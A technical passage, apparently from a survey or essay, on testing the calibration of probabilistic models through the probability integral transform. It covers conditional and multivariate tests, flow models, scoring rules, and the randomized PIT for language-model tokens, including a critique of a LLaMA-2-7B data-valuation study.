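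Nobody has a formula for the distribution of x when x is an image with hundreds of pixels, but Wilkinson and Ferro's criterion doesn't require one. The analyst only has to check that the PIT value of θ is uniform and independent of x. In a time series, dependence between successive PIT values is often a sign that they depend on x, but independent simulations provide no such sign.

### Models that use only part of the input

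Zhao, Dalmasso and colleagues (2021), in *Diagnostics for Conditional Density Models and Bayesian Inference Algorithms*, prove a more general result. Let f(y | x) be the true density of an outcome y given x, and let g(x) be any summary of the input. If the model's density is

f̂(y | x) = f(y | g(x)),

then its PIT values are uniform. Among cases with the same summary, the outcomes follow the forecast, so their PIT values are uniform, and they stay uniform when the analyst pools the groups. The model that ignores its input is the case where g is constant. A linear model uses the inputs only through a weighted sum, and a model that selects variables drops some of them, so both can pass while being wrong for most inputs. These models are also auto-calibrated, so grouping cases by forecast would not reveal the error either.

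In their first example, two inputs x₁ and x₂ are standard normal with a correlation of 0.8, and the outcome is N(x₁ + x₂, 1). One model uses only x₁, so its forecast should be close to N(1.8x₁, 1.36). At x₁ = 1 and x₂ = 0, the true distribution is N(1, 1), so 79 per cent of outcomes fall below the model's median. At some other values of x₂, the error has the opposite sign, and the errors cancel over all inputs, as the mixture forecaster's did over time. On 200 test cases, both this model and a model that used both inputs passed the usual PIT tests.

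### Regressing PIT values on the input

To find such errors, Zhao and colleagues estimate the distribution of PIT values at each input. Their local coverage test has four steps:

1. Compute the PIT value of each test case.
2. For each level α on a grid, mark the cases whose PIT value is below α, and fit a regression that predicts the mark from x. Its prediction r̂(α, x) estimates the share of PIT values below α at input x, which should equal α.
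3. Average (r̂(α, x) − α)² over the grid to get the test statistic T(x).
4. Replace the PIT values with random uniform numbers, refit the regressions and recompute T(x). Repeat this many times. The p-value is the share of simulated statistics larger than the original one.

Any regression method works, including a neural network for images. The simulation in step 4 takes little compute because it refits only the regressions, not the model being tested. It gives the right null distribution because a correct model's PIT values are uniform and do not depend on x. A global version averages T(x) over the test inputs. In the example with two inputs, this version rejected the model that used only x₁ (p = 0.004) and did not reject the other (p = 0.894).

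Zhao and colleagues recommend running the global test first, then local tests with a correction for testing many inputs. A plot of r̂(α, x) against α shows how the forecast is miscalibrated at a given input. For example, a curve above the diagonal means the forecast is too high.

They also tested a network that infers a galaxy's rotation angle from a simulated image of 20 by 20 pixels. Nine-tenths of the galaxies were fairly round and the rest were very elongated. They chose the network with the lowest loss on 1,000 separate images, but the global test rejected it, with a p-value below 0.001. In the local tests, it was generally accurate for the round galaxies but badly biased for the elongated ones. They could use the loss to pick the best candidate network, but not to tell that it was wrong for a tenth of the galaxies.

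These p-values come from one test set per example, so they do not give a detection rate. The test's power depends on how well the regression predicts the marks, so a poor regression will miss real errors. The regression also uses data from similar inputs, so a rejection at one input may be due to an error at a neighbouring one.

### Searching for the error with CoLT

The local test works with one number per case, but a posterior often covers many parameters. Simulation-based calibration, the field's usual check, separately ranks each true parameter among the network's draws. This is a pooled PIT test, so a network that always gives the prior passes it. *CoLT* (Chen, Bansal and Scott, 2025) tests all the parameters together and searches for the inputs and regions where the network is wrong.

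The conditional localization test, or CoLT, chooses a centre c(x) in parameter space for each input. It then computes

U = the share of the network's draws for x that lie closer to c(x) than the true θ does.

This is the PIT value of a distance, so for any function c fixed in advance, U is uniform if the network is right. The power of the test depends on c. In the example with x = θ + e, the network that always gives N(0, 1) passes if the centre is fixed at 0, because U is then exactly uniform. If the centre is x/2, the difference between the true parameter and the centre has variance 1/2, while the difference for the network's draws has variance 3/2 over all inputs. The average of U is then (2/π) · arctan(1/√3) = 1/3 instead of 1/2, which is almost six standard deviations too low with 100 simulations.

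Chen and colleagues prove that the network equals the true posterior at almost every input if, for every choice of the centre c(x), the two give balls of every radius the same probability on average over x. The proof picks, for each x, the ball where the true posterior's probability most exceeds the network's. If these excesses average zero, there is no excess at almost every input. The same argument rules out deficits, and shrinking the balls shows that the densities are equal. A centre that does not depend on x is not enough, because an excess at one input can cancel a deficit at another.

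In practice, one neural network learns c(x), and another learns a distance measure that can follow a curved distribution. Both are trained to make U as far from uniform as possible. The analyst then fixes both networks and applies a Kolmogorov–Smirnov test to new simulations, so the training does not raise the test's false positive rate.

The experiments compare CoLT with three baselines. Simulation-based calibration uses a Kolmogorov–Smirnov test for each parameter, with a Bonferroni correction. TARP also ranks distances, but from randomly drawn centres. If those centres do not depend on x, it too accepts the prior as a calibrated posterior. C2ST trains a classifier to tell true pairs of θ and x from pairs generated by the network.

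In the first experiment, the true posterior lies along thin branches of a tree-shaped curve in two dimensions, and the sign of x determines the branch. The wrong posterior adds a little normal noise to each draw. At a nominal size of 5 per cent, the detection rates were:

| Standard deviation of the noise | CoLT | C2ST |
|---|---|---|
| 0.015 | 87.7% | 0.0% |
| 0.040 | 100% | 6.5% |

TARP and simulation-based calibration did somewhat better than C2ST but much worse than CoLT. C2ST's rejection rate of zero suggests a problem with the baseline, since a test with the right size would reject 5 per cent of the time even if it could not detect the error.

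The larger benchmark uses normal posteriors whose mean and covariance depend on x, and curved versions of these posteriors, with up to 100 parameters. The errors include wrong covariances, heavy tails and spurious extra modes. Each test used 100 simulated pairs and 500 draws from the wrong posterior for each pair. On the normal posteriors, CoLT matched or beat C2ST and consistently beat the other two. On the curved posteriors, CoLT with a learned distance was clearly the best, while CoLT with ordinary distance was much weaker at detecting heavy tails and some covariance errors.

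The rates come from 200 test batches for each of three training runs, so they give little information about how often training fails. Training failures matter because CoLT can miss an error if its networks are too small or poorly trained, so a pass means only that the search found no error. Chen and colleagues also acknowledge that their benchmark errors are simpler than those of real networks.

### Latent calibration for flow models

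A normalizing flow turns a standard normal vector z, called the latent vector, into an outcome y = T(z; x) by an invertible function T. The density of y has a formula, but the conditional distribution of one coordinate given some of the others usually does not. Flow matching gives a similar map in another way. As *Artifact-Conditioned Interval Diagnostics for Flow-Matching Neural Posterior Estimation* (2026) describes, training draws a straight line from a normal draw z₀ to an outcome y,

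zₜ = (1 − t)z₀ + t · y,

and teaches a network to predict the velocity y − z₀ from zₜ, t and x. To generate an outcome, the computer starts from a normal draw and follows the predicted velocities from t = 0 to t = 1.

An analyst can run either kind of model backwards to find the latent vector of an observed outcome. If the model is right for every input, this vector is standard normal whatever x is, and applying Φ to each coordinate gives independent uniform values. In a flow that builds the outcome one coordinate at a time, with each coordinate increasing in its own latent value, the transformed values are the Rosenblatt PIT values.

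Dheur and Ben Taieb (2025), in *Multivariate Latent Recalibration for Conditional Normalizing Flows*, test only the length of the latent vector. With d outputs, a correct model gives a length L that follows the chi distribution with d degrees of freedom, so

U = F_χ(L), with L = ‖T⁻¹(y; x)‖,

is uniform. They call a model latent calibrated if U is uniform over all cases. In a flow that builds coordinates one at a time, L² is Dovern and Manner's Z². The tests by Dheur and Ben Taieb cover normalizing flows, but the definition needs only an invertible map and a known latent distribution, so it also suits flow matching.

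Their recalibration method replaces each latent length l with r(l) = F_L⁻¹(F_χ(l)), where F_L is the distribution of lengths observed on separate calibration data. The direction of the vector stays the same. If observed latent vectors are 1.5 times too long, for example, the method stretches the latent distribution by 1.5, which widens the forecasts. The recalibrated model still has an explicit density. With n calibration cases, the probability that the new U is at most α lies within

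(1 + λ)/(n + 1)

of α, where λ measures how far the smoothed estimate of F_L departs from the observed ranks. For n = 999 and λ = 1, the margin is 0.002. This holds however wrong the original model is.

Dheur and Ben Taieb tested the method on 29 tabular datasets with 2 to 16 outputs. Before recalibration, the calibration error (the average gap between the distribution of U and the uniform distribution) was as high as 0.29. Recalibration reduced it substantially on most datasets. It also improved the likelihood on most datasets, but barely changed the energy score, which measures distances between forecast draws and outcomes. The finite-sample guarantee does not cover these results, because Dheur and Ben Taieb reused the validation data for recalibration.

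For a model of animal pictures with 196,608 outputs, the error fell from 0.47, close to the maximum of 0.5, to 0.009. The original error was less serious than it looks. In that many dimensions, the latent length should average 443.4 with a standard deviation of only 0.7, so a latent vector that is 1 per cent too long is six standard deviations above the mean. The model's average code length, a rescaled log-likelihood, improved only from 5.477 to 5.465 bits per output.

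Latent calibration is much weaker than full conditional calibration. It ignores the direction of the latent vector, so a model that forecasts N(0, 1) passes even if every outcome is positive, provided the outcomes' absolute values have the right distribution. It also pools over inputs. In the example with x = θ + e, the network that always gives the prior is latent calibrated because its latent value is θ itself, so recalibration would not change it.

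No recalibration method can guarantee correct coverage for each input without assumptions about the data, unless its prediction regions are trivial. Laplante (2026), in *A Post-Processing Conformal Prediction Approach for Conditional Coverage via Pivotal Scores*, studies regions that contain every outcome whose score, such as its latent length, is below a cutoff found on calibration data. For independent cases, coverage is the same at every input for every cutoff level if and only if the score's distribution does not depend on the input.

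In one of Laplante's examples, the input x is uniform between 0 and 1, and the spread of the outcome is proportional to 1/(1 + x). A single cutoff covers 90 per cent of outcomes overall, but 80 per cent at x = 0 and 96 per cent at x = 1. To correct this, Laplante replaces the score with its estimated PIT value given x. This requires estimating the conditional distribution of only one number, even when the outcome has many dimensions, but the result depends on how accurate that estimate is.

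A simpler compromise is to recalibrate by group. *Artifact-Conditioned Interval Diagnostics for Flow-Matching Neural Posterior Estimation* compares one width factor per parameter with a separate factor for each type of artefact in simulated gravitational-wave data. Both methods change only the widths of the intervals, so they cannot correct a posterior that is in the wrong place or has the wrong correlations.

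### Scoring rules for models that only produce samples

Some models produce draws but no usable density or conditional distributions. With one output, the share of draws at or below the outcome approximates the PIT value. With several outputs, the Rosenblatt transform needs the distribution of each output given the observed values of the earlier ones, and few or no draws will match those values closely. Knüppel, Krüger and Pohle (2023), in *Score-based calibration testing for multivariate forecast distributions*, instead use a proper scoring rule to reduce each outcome to one number.

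For the energy score, the analyst takes two sets of draws from the forecast, then computes the average distance to the first set from the outcome and from each draw in the second set. U is the share of the second set whose average distance is no greater than the outcome's. If the density is available, the analyst can use the log score instead, and U is the share of draws with a density at least as high as the outcome's. Both versions of U are uniform if the forecast is auto-calibrated, so the analyst can apply Knüppel's raw-moment test. A simpler test compares only the average score with the average that the forecasts imply.

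They repeated Dovern and Manner's simulations with four outputs and 200 forecasts, but rescaled the Student t distribution to have the same covariance as the normal model. All the tests had sizes close to 5 per cent. Their power was:

| Error in the model | Z²† | Log score, PIT | Energy score, PIT | Log score, average | Energy score, average |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| True standard deviations are 1.1 | 79% | 86% | 69% | 95% | 85% |
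| True correlations are 0.4, not 0.5 | 63% | 39% | 17% | 57% | 5% |
| Student t distribution, 8 degrees of freedom | 88% | 94% | 80% | 6% | 12% |
| Volatility changes over time | 48% | 56% | 45% | 52% | 50% |

The energy score has little power against the wrong correlations because it uses ordinary distance. The average squared distance from the centre is 4 with either correlation, so only the shape of the distance distribution changes. This change is easier to detect with more outputs, and with 50 outputs the PIT version always rejected. The average log score fails against the Student t distribution because, for a normal forecast, it depends only on the mean and covariance, which are correct here.

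Errors can also cancel in the average score. Knüppel and colleagues tested joint forecasts of US growth, inflation and interest rates from 1965 to 2021. A model with constant parameters was overconfident before the mid-1980s and mostly underconfident afterwards. The average-score tests did not reject it at the 5 per cent level, but the PIT versions rejected it at every horizon, with p-values of at most 1.2 per cent.

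Both scores measure how unusual an outcome is under the forecast but not in which direction, so tests based on them also pass the N(0, 1) forecast whose outcomes are all positive. For a normal forecast, the log score gives the same U as the latent length. The tests also pass a network that ignores its input but gives the right overall distribution, because their null hypothesis is auto-calibration.

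### Choosing what to keep with a pre-rank function

In *Assessing the calibration of multivariate probabilistic forecasts*, Allen, Ziegel and Ginsbourger (2023) argue that a single all-purpose number makes it hard to tell what is wrong with the forecasts. They work with weather ensembles, which are small sets of simulated outcomes. A pre-rank function ρ turns each ensemble member and the observed outcome into a number, and the analyst records where the outcome's number ranks among those of the members. If the forecasts are correct, all ranks are equally likely. This holds for almost any function, so the analyst can choose one for each feature of interest.

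They compared several functions on normal forecasts with 10 outputs, 20 ensemble members and 10,000 cases.

| Pre-rank function | What it detects | What it discards |
|---|---|---|
| Average of the outputs | bias, and slightly wrong spread or correlation | differences between outputs |
| Variance across the outputs | wrong spread or correlation | a shift common to all outputs |
| Similarity of neighbouring outputs, relative to that variance | wrong correlation | common shifts and overall spread |
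| Average rank over the outputs | direction of bias | most errors in spread |
| Band depth (how central the outcome is) | wrong spread | direction of bias |

The energy score gave histograms of almost the same shape for every error. Each ensemble member's average distance to the ensemble includes its zero distance to itself, which lowers the average by a twentieth when there are 20 members. The outcome therefore tends to look too far away by comparison. Knüppel and colleagues avoid this by using two separate sets of draws.

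All the functions on the list can also miss an error. In a second simulation, Allen and colleagues forecast a field on a 30 by 30 grid and stretched its correlations by a quarter in one direction. None of the general functions detected this. A function that compares variation along different directions detected it clearly, but someone had to think of testing for differences between directions. Using several functions also requires a correction for multiple testing.

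A pre-rank function, as defined in *Calibrated Multivariate Distributional Regression with Pre-Rank Regularization* (2026), may depend on the input as well as the outcome. It can therefore detect a model that ignores its input. In the example with x = θ + e, the PIT value of ρ = x · θ under the network that always gives N(0, 1) is above 0.5 whenever x and θ have the same sign. This happens 75 per cent of the time, compared with 50 per cent for a calibrated model. CoLT's distance from c(x) is also a pre-rank function that depends on the input, with the centre c(x) found by training.

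An analyst with no particular function in mind can regress the values of U from any of these reductions on the input. Zhao and colleagues do this with the log-score version of U, which is the share of the forecast distribution that has a higher density than the outcome. The regression can detect errors that cancel across inputs, but it does not recover the information that the reduction discarded. For example, if the forecast is always N(0, 1) and the outcomes are distributed as the absolute value of an N(0, 1) draw, the log-score U is uniform at every input even though the forecast is wrong at every input.

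## A four-token vocabulary: the transform for discrete, unordered outputs

A language model predicts text one token at a time, where a token is a word or a piece of a word from a fixed vocabulary. At each step it assigns every token in the vocabulary a probability conditional on the text so far. The Rosenblatt transform uses conditional probabilities like these, but the ordinary PIT of a discrete outcome is not uniform even if the model is right. The PIT also depends on which outcomes count as lower than the observed one, and tokens have no natural order, so the analyst has to choose one.

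### The randomized PIT

Suppose the vocabulary has four tokens, A, B, C and D, with probabilities 0.5, 0.3, 0.15 and 0.05. With the tokens in that order, the ordinary PIT can only be 0.5, 0.8, 0.95 or 1, and it averages 0.68 under a correct model instead of 0.5.

The randomized PIT gives each token an interval as long as its probability. The intervals lie end to end between 0 and 1 in the chosen order, and the PIT value is a random point in the interval of the token y that occurred:

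u = P(tokens listed before y) + v · P(y),

where v is a fresh uniform draw between 0 and 1. If C occurs and v is 0.4, then u = 0.8 + 0.4 · 0.15 = 0.86. If the analyst lists C first, the same token and the same draw give u = 0.4 · 0.15 = 0.06.

If the model is right, C occurs 15 per cent of the time, which is also the share of the scale its interval takes up. Every other token's frequency also matches the length of its interval, so u is uniform. Successive PIT values are also independent, by the same argument as in Rosenblatt's theorem. *A powerful goodness-of-fit test using the probability integral transform of order statistics* (2025) states the result for sequences of numbers and credits the proof to Brockwell (2007). *Reframing Data Value for Large Language Models Through the Lens of Plausibility* (2024) proposes the transform for testing text against a language model.

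In October 2026, Covington and Miller extended the transform to outcomes of almost any kind, including tokens, graphs and matrices. They showed that the PIT values are independent and uniform if and only if the data follow the reference law, whatever fixed order the outcomes are put in. With a finite vocabulary, if a token has true probability p and the model gives it q, the PIT histogram has height p/q over that token's interval. Uniform PIT values give a height of 1 everywhere, so p must equal q for every token.

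### How far a new order can move a PIT value

Changing the token order changes a PIT value only if some tokens move from one side of the observed token to the other. Covington and Miller let the analyst fix the order of some pairs of outcomes and leave others open. They show that the PIT value can change by at most the total probability of the outcomes whose order relative to the observed one is open. If no order is imposed, these are all the other tokens, so the bound is one minus the observed token's probability.

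The bound for C is 0.85. When v is 0.4, moving C from last place to first reaches this bound by changing its PIT value from 0.91 to 0.06. If the model had given the observed token a probability of 0.99, reordering could change its PIT value by at most 0.01. The order therefore matters most for tokens to which the model assigns low probability. An analyst can tighten the bound by fixing part of the order. For example, if A and B must come before C and D, only D can move from one side of C to the other, and the bound for C falls to 0.05.

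Text already has an index order, because the model predicts each token from those before it. But if a model writes two replies to the same prompt independently, the analyst can put either reply first. Both orders give the same PIT values, by another of Covington and Miller's theorems. In general, changing the order has no effect if each coordinate is independent of those that may come either before or after it, given those that must come before it.

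### The same information but different power

An analyst who knows the model and the order can recover the text from the PIT values. A first value of 0.86 lies in C's interval, so the first token was C. That token determines the model's distribution for the second token, which the analyst can then identify from the second PIT value, and so on. Covington and Miller use this reconstruction to prove that the PIT values contain all the information in the original data, whichever fixed order the analyst uses. This works only if the model gives positive probability to every text that can occur. If it rules out some tokens, their intervals have zero length, and two of those tokens can have the same PIT value.

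It follows that the transform preserves every f-divergence between the true distribution and the model. For one token, an f-divergence has the form

D = Σ q · f(p/q),

where the sum runs over the vocabulary and f is a convex function with f(1) = 0. Taking f(t) = t · log t gives the Kullback-Leibler divergence, and f(t) = |t − 1|/2 gives total variation. In the PIT histogram, q is the width of a token's bar and p/q is its height. Reordering the tokens moves the bars without changing their widths or heights, so the sum stays the same.

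Likewise, for the first m tokens of a text, the divergence of their PIT values from uniformity equals the divergence between the true and model distributions of those tokens. If the first hundred tokens follow the model and later ones do not, the first hundred PIT values contain no evidence of the error, whatever the component order.

However, the power of a particular test depends on where the bars are. One of Covington and Miller's examples is a random graph with edges that are independent under the model. Suppose the model gives the first of five possible edges probability 1/16 and each of the others probability 1/2, but the first edge is in fact always present. The test rejects the model if the PIT value is above 15/16.

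If the graphs that contain the first edge come last in the order, they fill the top sixteenth of the scale, and the test always rejects. If we sort by the other four edges first, the same graphs occupy 16 intervals of length 1/256, spread evenly over the scale. Only one of these intervals lies above 15/16, so the test rejects a sixteenth of the time, as often as it rejects a correct model. The Kullback-Leibler divergence is log 16 in both orders.

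The analyst can restore full power in the second order by rejecting whenever the PIT value falls in any of the 16 intervals. Covington and Miller show that any test can be moved between orders by reconstructing the data and transforming them again in the other order. This has limited practical use, because nobody would think to test those 16 intervals without already knowing the simpler test. Covington and Miller leave open how to choose orders in which simple tests detect the most plausible errors.

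### A model with the wrong temperature

Temperature controls how varied a language model's output is. A temperature of T raises every probability to the power 1/T and rescales the results to add up to 1. If the true probabilities are proportional to the square roots of the model's, which corresponds to a temperature of 2, the model is overconfident. It gives too much probability to the most likely token and too little to the unlikely ones.

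| Token | Model's probability | True probability | Height of PIT histogram |
|---|---|---|---|
| A | 0.50 | 0.379 | 0.76 |
| B | 0.30 | 0.294 | 0.98 |
| C | 0.15 | 0.208 | 1.38 |
| D | 0.05 | 0.120 | 2.40 |

If the analyst lists the tokens from most to least probable, the histogram rises from left to right and the mean PIT value is 0.58. In the reverse order, the mean is 0.42.

If the analyst draws a new random order for each token, the mean PIT value is 0.5 even though the model is wrong. Every order has a reverse that mirrors the intervals, so C's interval is centred on 0.875 in one and 0.125 in the other. Each token's PIT value therefore averages exactly 0.5 over all orders, so the token frequencies don't affect the mean.

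The error still gives the histogram a rough U shape. All four tokens are equally likely to come first, whatever the length of their intervals, so the height at the left edge is the unweighted average of the four heights in the table, 1.38. The centre falls in A's interval more often than the edges do, and that interval covers half the scale and has a height of 0.76. Averaged over all 24 orders, the height is 1.38 within 0.05 of either end and between 0.87 and 1.04 elsewhere.

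The U is much harder to detect than the shift in the mean. The next table gives the number of tokens needed for the expected departure to reach 1.96 standard errors, at which point a test at the 5 per cent level rejects about half the time. These counts apply when the model gives the same four probabilities at every position.

| Statistic | Component order | Tokens needed |
|---|---|---|
| Mean of the randomized PIT | most to least probable | 45 |
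| Spread of the randomized PIT | random each time | 300 |
| Average log score | none | 27 |

Pooling values from different random orders loses information, because the histogram doesn't record which order produced each value. The Kullback-Leibler divergence from uniformity is 0.061 per token in any fixed order, but 0.010 for the pooled histogram. This is consistent with Covington and Miller's theorem, which is about a fixed order. Other ways of pooling evidence across orders may still work, such as averaging e-values, which Pournaderi does for real-valued outputs.

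The log score is the negative logarithm of the probability the model assigned to the observed token, so it does not require the tokens to be ordered. It would average 1.14 if the model were correct, but it averages 1.37. *Calibration tests for count data* (Wei and Held, 2014) also builds tests on proper scoring rules, and reports that they control false rejections well and have enough power to detect miscalibrated forecasts.

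But the average score misses errors that leave it unchanged. Suppose a model gives two tokens a probability of 0.5 each, when one of them actually occurs 90 per cent of the time. The log score is the same whichever token occurs, so its average matches the value the model implies. The PIT histogram shows the error if the more frequent token always comes first in the ordering. If the more frequent token varies with the context and comes first only half the time, the pooled histogram is flat and misses the error too.

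### Orders computed from the past

In real text, the order of tokens from most to least probable changes from one position to the next. For example, "York" is likely after "New" and unlikely almost everywhere else. Covington and Miller prove their results for orders fixed in advance. The extension to orders computed from the preceding tokens is my own and takes only a few lines.

We replace each token by its rank in the order computed for its position, breaking ties by a fixed rule. Given the earlier tokens, each rank corresponds to exactly one token, so the text and its sequence of ranks determine each other, and the model implies a distribution over rank sequences. Ranks have a fixed order, so Covington and Miller's theorems apply to them directly, and the randomized PIT of each rank equals that of its token. The PIT values are therefore independent and uniform if and only if the model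 is right, and the transform preserves f-divergences.

As with the currencies, the order must not depend on the outcome being tested. In the extreme case, an analyst always lists the observed token first, so the PIT value is v times that token's probability. With the four tokens, its mean is 0.18 even under a correct model.

The analyst can also use a second model to choose the token order. If the analyst lists tokens by the ratio of the second model's probability to the tested model's, from lowest to highest, and the second model is correct, the PIT histogram rises steadily from left to right. For a temperature error, this is the same as listing them from most to least probable. An analyst who trusts the second model's actual probabilities can skip the transform and multiply the observed tokens' ratios to get an e-value, which needs no token order. In the temperature example, the e-value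 would reach 20 after about 49 tokens.

### What the random draw costs

The random draw adds noise to every PIT value. Under a correct model, this noise accounts for a share Σqᵢ³ of the variance, where q₁, q₂, … are the probabilities of the possible outcomes. The share is 16 per cent in the four-token example. It is about 1 per cent for a Poisson count with a mean of 10, because no single count is very likely. If the model gives one token a probability of 0.99, the share is 97 per cent.

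This matters for text because many tokens are nearly certain. Suppose the model correctly gives one token a probability of 0.99 at four positions in five, and at the fifth it gives the four probabilities above with the wrong temperature. With tokens listed from most to least probable, it now takes about 1,130 tokens for the mean of the randomized PIT to be 1.96 standard errors from 1/2. Using the midpoint of each interval instead of a random point reduces this to about 220 tokens.

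The analyst does not need a simulation to test the midpoints. If the model is right, each midpoint has a mean of 1/2 given the past and a variance of (1 − Σqᵢ³)/12. These numbers are the same in every order, and the analyst can compute them from the probabilities that the model gave along the observed text. In a long text,

Z = Σₜ (mₜ − ½) / √(Σₜ (1 − Σᵢ qₜᵢ³)/12)

is approximately standard normal, where mₜ is the midpoint at position t and qₜᵢ is the probability of token i there. Near-certain positions add almost nothing to the top or the bottom of this ratio, so they no longer hide the others.

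Under Covington and Miller's theorem, the randomized PIT preserves all the information, but only in the sense that some test of the randomized values has full power. That test would first identify the token from its PIT value, which removes the noise. Simple tests of the mean or of uniformity treat the position within the interval as if it were data, so removing the noise still helps them.

### Non-random histograms for counts

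Czado, Gneiting and Held (2009), in *Predictive Model Assessment for Count Data*, proposed a PIT histogram without random draws. Instead of picking one point, the analyst spreads each observation evenly over its interval. If the interval runs from a to b, the observation contributes

I(u) = 0 for u ≤ a, (u − a)/(b − a) for u between a and b, and 1 for u ≥ b.

The average of I(u) over all observations replaces the share of PIT values at or below u. With ten bins, an occurrence of C, whose interval is 0.8 to 0.95, adds two-thirds of an observation to the ninth bin and one-third to the tenth.

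*Spatio-temporal modeling for record-breaking temperature events in Spain* (2024) reads the histogram in the usual way, taking a U shape as a sign that forecasts are too narrow, a hump that they are too wide, and a slope that they are biased. *Latent Gaussian Count Time Series* (2018) uses the same histogram for forecasts conditional on the series' past.

*Theory and Inference for a Class of Observation-driven Models* (2012) reports only the randomized PIT for a series of counts from trading in Ericsson shares, on the grounds that the two versions usually lead to the same conclusion. That is plausible for histograms of counts that take many values, because each interval is short, but less so for forecasts with only a few possible outcomes, especially when testing for dependence between neighbouring values.

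### Interest-rate decisions: a test with four outcomes

Kheifets and Velasco (2017), in *New goodness-of-fit diagnostics for conditional discrete response models*, turned the non-random version into a formal test and measured the loss from randomization. Their first statistic compares the average of Iₜ(u) with u. The second compares the average of Iₜ(u₁) · Iₜ₋₁(u₂) with u₁u₂, like Kheifets's test of neighbouring pairs for continuous outcomes. If the model is right, Iₜ(u) has mean u given the past, so both differences have expected value zero.

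They also consider a compromise, which is to repeat the random draws M times and average the results. The variance of this average is

(1/M) · (variance with one draw) + (1 − 1/M) · (variance without draws).

For the four-token model at u = 0.25, one observation has a variance of 0.1875 with a single random draw and 0.0625 with the non-random version, so averaging ten draws gives a variance of 0.075. More draws bring the result closer to the non-random version, which is also quicker to compute.

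The variance of Iₜ(u) depends on the model's probabilities, so the ordinary Kolmogorov–Smirnov table does not apply. Kheifets and Velasco instead find critical values with the parametric bootstrap.

Their application is to monthly changes in the US federal funds rate from 1990 to 2006, sorted into four categories from a large cut to a rise. The models predict the category from inflation and a measure of economic activity. A static model leaves out the previous month's category, and a dynamic one includes it. In simulations of 200 months, they generated data from a fitted dynamic model and tested the static one. The rejection rates at the 5 per cent level were:

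| Version | Pairs of neighbouring months | Pooled months |
|---|---|---|
| No random draws | 98.5% | 13.6% |
| Average of 50 draws | 97.3% | 11.6% |
| Average of 25 draws | 95.2% | 9.8% |
| One draw | 33.2% | 7.5% |

The non-random test of pairs rejected correct static models 4 to 7 per cent of the time, so its power does not come from rejecting correct models too often. The pooled tests have little power because the model's error is in the dynamics. None of the tests reliably distinguished normal random shocks from logistic ones, which give almost the same category probabilities.

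With the real data, the choice of test changes the conclusion. Kheifets and Velasco tested eight static models, combining four measures of economic activity with the two shapes. The non-random test of pairs rejected all eight, with p-values of at most 0.003. With one random draw per month, the same test rejected none at the 5 per cent level, with p-values from 0.08 to 0.80.

Kheifets and Velasco did not have to choose an order for the outcomes, because rate changes are naturally ordered from cuts to rises. Tokens have no natural order, so the result of the non-random version still depends on the order chosen, even though this version removes the noise from the random draw.

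## Text scored by LLaMA-2-7B: the test on a language model

A real language model has a vocabulary of tens of thousands of tokens, and almost every long context occurs only once. Even two-token contexts number about a billion with a vocabulary of 32,000, so nobody can check the next-token distributions one context at a time. The Rosenblatt transform puts all of these distributions on one scale. Rammal, Zhou and Diggavi used it this way in *Reframing Data Value for Large Language Models Through the Lens of Plausibility* (2024), an early application to a large language model. They wanted to price data. They argue that a model's owner gains little by buying text the model could have generated, so they measure how far a text departs from what the model would produce.

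### From tokens to a value

Rammal and colleagues number the tokens of the vocabulary and use that numbering as the component order. Their method then has five steps:

1. Run the text through the model to get the probability of every token at each position, given the tokens before it.
2. Compute a randomized PIT value for each token that occurred.
3. Estimate D, the Kullback-Leibler divergence of the pooled PIT values from the uniform distribution.
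4. If D is above a threshold ε, return D as the value of the text.
5. If D is below ε, test the PIT values for independence. Return D if they pass, and a fixed amount α if they fail.

They set ε to 0.05 and α to 0.1. Step 5 is there because dependent PIT values can have a flat histogram.

One of the independence tests is the maximum-of-t test, from Donald Knuth's textbook *The Art of Computer Programming*. It splits the sequence into groups of t values and keeps the largest value in each. If the values are independent and uniform, the largest is at or below x with probability xᵗ, and a Kolmogorov–Smirnov test compares the observed maxima with that distribution. For t = 2, for example, both values should be below 0.5 in a quarter of the groups. A larger share suggests that low values tend to follow low values.

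The printed formula for the value does not match these steps. It reads

value = α + 1{not independent, or D > ε} · (D − α).

Under this formula a text that passes both checks gets 0.1, and a dependent text with a flat histogram gets its own small D, which is the wrong way round. The published results also contradict the formula. The model's own text has a value of 0.0092, and if that is an average over several texts, more than 90 per cent of them would have to have failed the independence test. Deleting the word "not" makes the formula match the description and the results.

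### The results

The model was LLaMA-2-7B, with a context of at most 512 tokens. The reference law includes a sampling rule as well as the model. Rammal and colleagues used a temperature of 0.6 and top-p sampling with p = 0.9, which keeps only the most probable tokens until their total probability passes 0.9. They also generated text with top-k sampling, which here keeps the five most probable tokens, and with another, unspecified temperature.

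| Text | Average length | Value |
|---|---|---|
| Generated by the model with the reference rule | 1,000 | 0.0092 |
| Generated with top-k sampling | 1,000 | 0.0163 |
| Generated at another temperature | 1,000 | 0.0185 |
| Random tokens | 2,499 | 0.2617 |
| Random characters | 7,739 | 0.1730 |
| Articles written after the model's release | 5,620 | 0.3352 |

The method separates generated text from everything else by a large margin, which is what a data buyer would first want from it. Its ranking of the other texts is less reassuring, because it values random characters half as much as real articles even though nobody would pay for them. Rammal and colleagues acknowledge that their measure of value ignores meaning. The table gives no spread across texts and no separate results for the independence tests.

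### Robustness or low power

Rammal and colleagues present the small values in the second and third rows as a sign of robustness, because the method still recognises the model's text when the sampling rule is unknown. That is a reasonable goal for pricing data. A calibration test, however, should reject a model with the wrong temperature, and failing to do so is a lack of power.

Texts from the other two sampling rules seem to count as the model's own more because of the threshold ε than because of the data. Even a correct model gives a positive D, because a finite sample never has a perfectly flat histogram. With k bins and n tokens, D averages about (k − 1)/(2n). Rammal and colleagues do not say how many bins they used, but 20 bins would give 0.0095 for 1,000 tokens, close to the 0.0092 in the table. (They describe joining the sorted PIT values with straight lines, but doing this literally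 would give about 0.58 for a correct model, more than any value they report.) With 20 bins and 1,000 tokens, a likelihood-ratio test at the 5 per cent level rejects when D is above 0.0151. If they did use 20 bins, typical texts from both of the other sampling rules would fail this test, and they count as the model's own only because ε is more than three times as high.

The token numbering also weakens the signal. A token's number has little to do with its probability, so the most likely token comes early in the order at some positions and late at others. In the four-token example, a temperature error had a divergence of 0.061 in any fixed order but only 0.010 after pooling over random orders. The varying order probably reduces the divergence here in much the same way.

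The loss of power is easier to see with top-p sampling, which rules some tokens out altogether. When the four tokens A, B, C and D have probabilities 0.5, 0.3, 0.15 and 0.05, top-p sampling with p = 0.9 never produces D. In text generated without this cut-off, D appears 5 per cent of the time. A single D proves that the text did not come from the reference rule, and there is a 95 per cent chance of seeing one within about 60 tokens. The Kullback-Leibler divergence between the two distributions is infinite, yet with 20 bins the pooled PIT values have a divergence of only 0.019, well under ε. Impossible tokens have intervals of zero length, so the transform puts them on the boundary between two other tokens, where they look like slightly unusual but permitted values.

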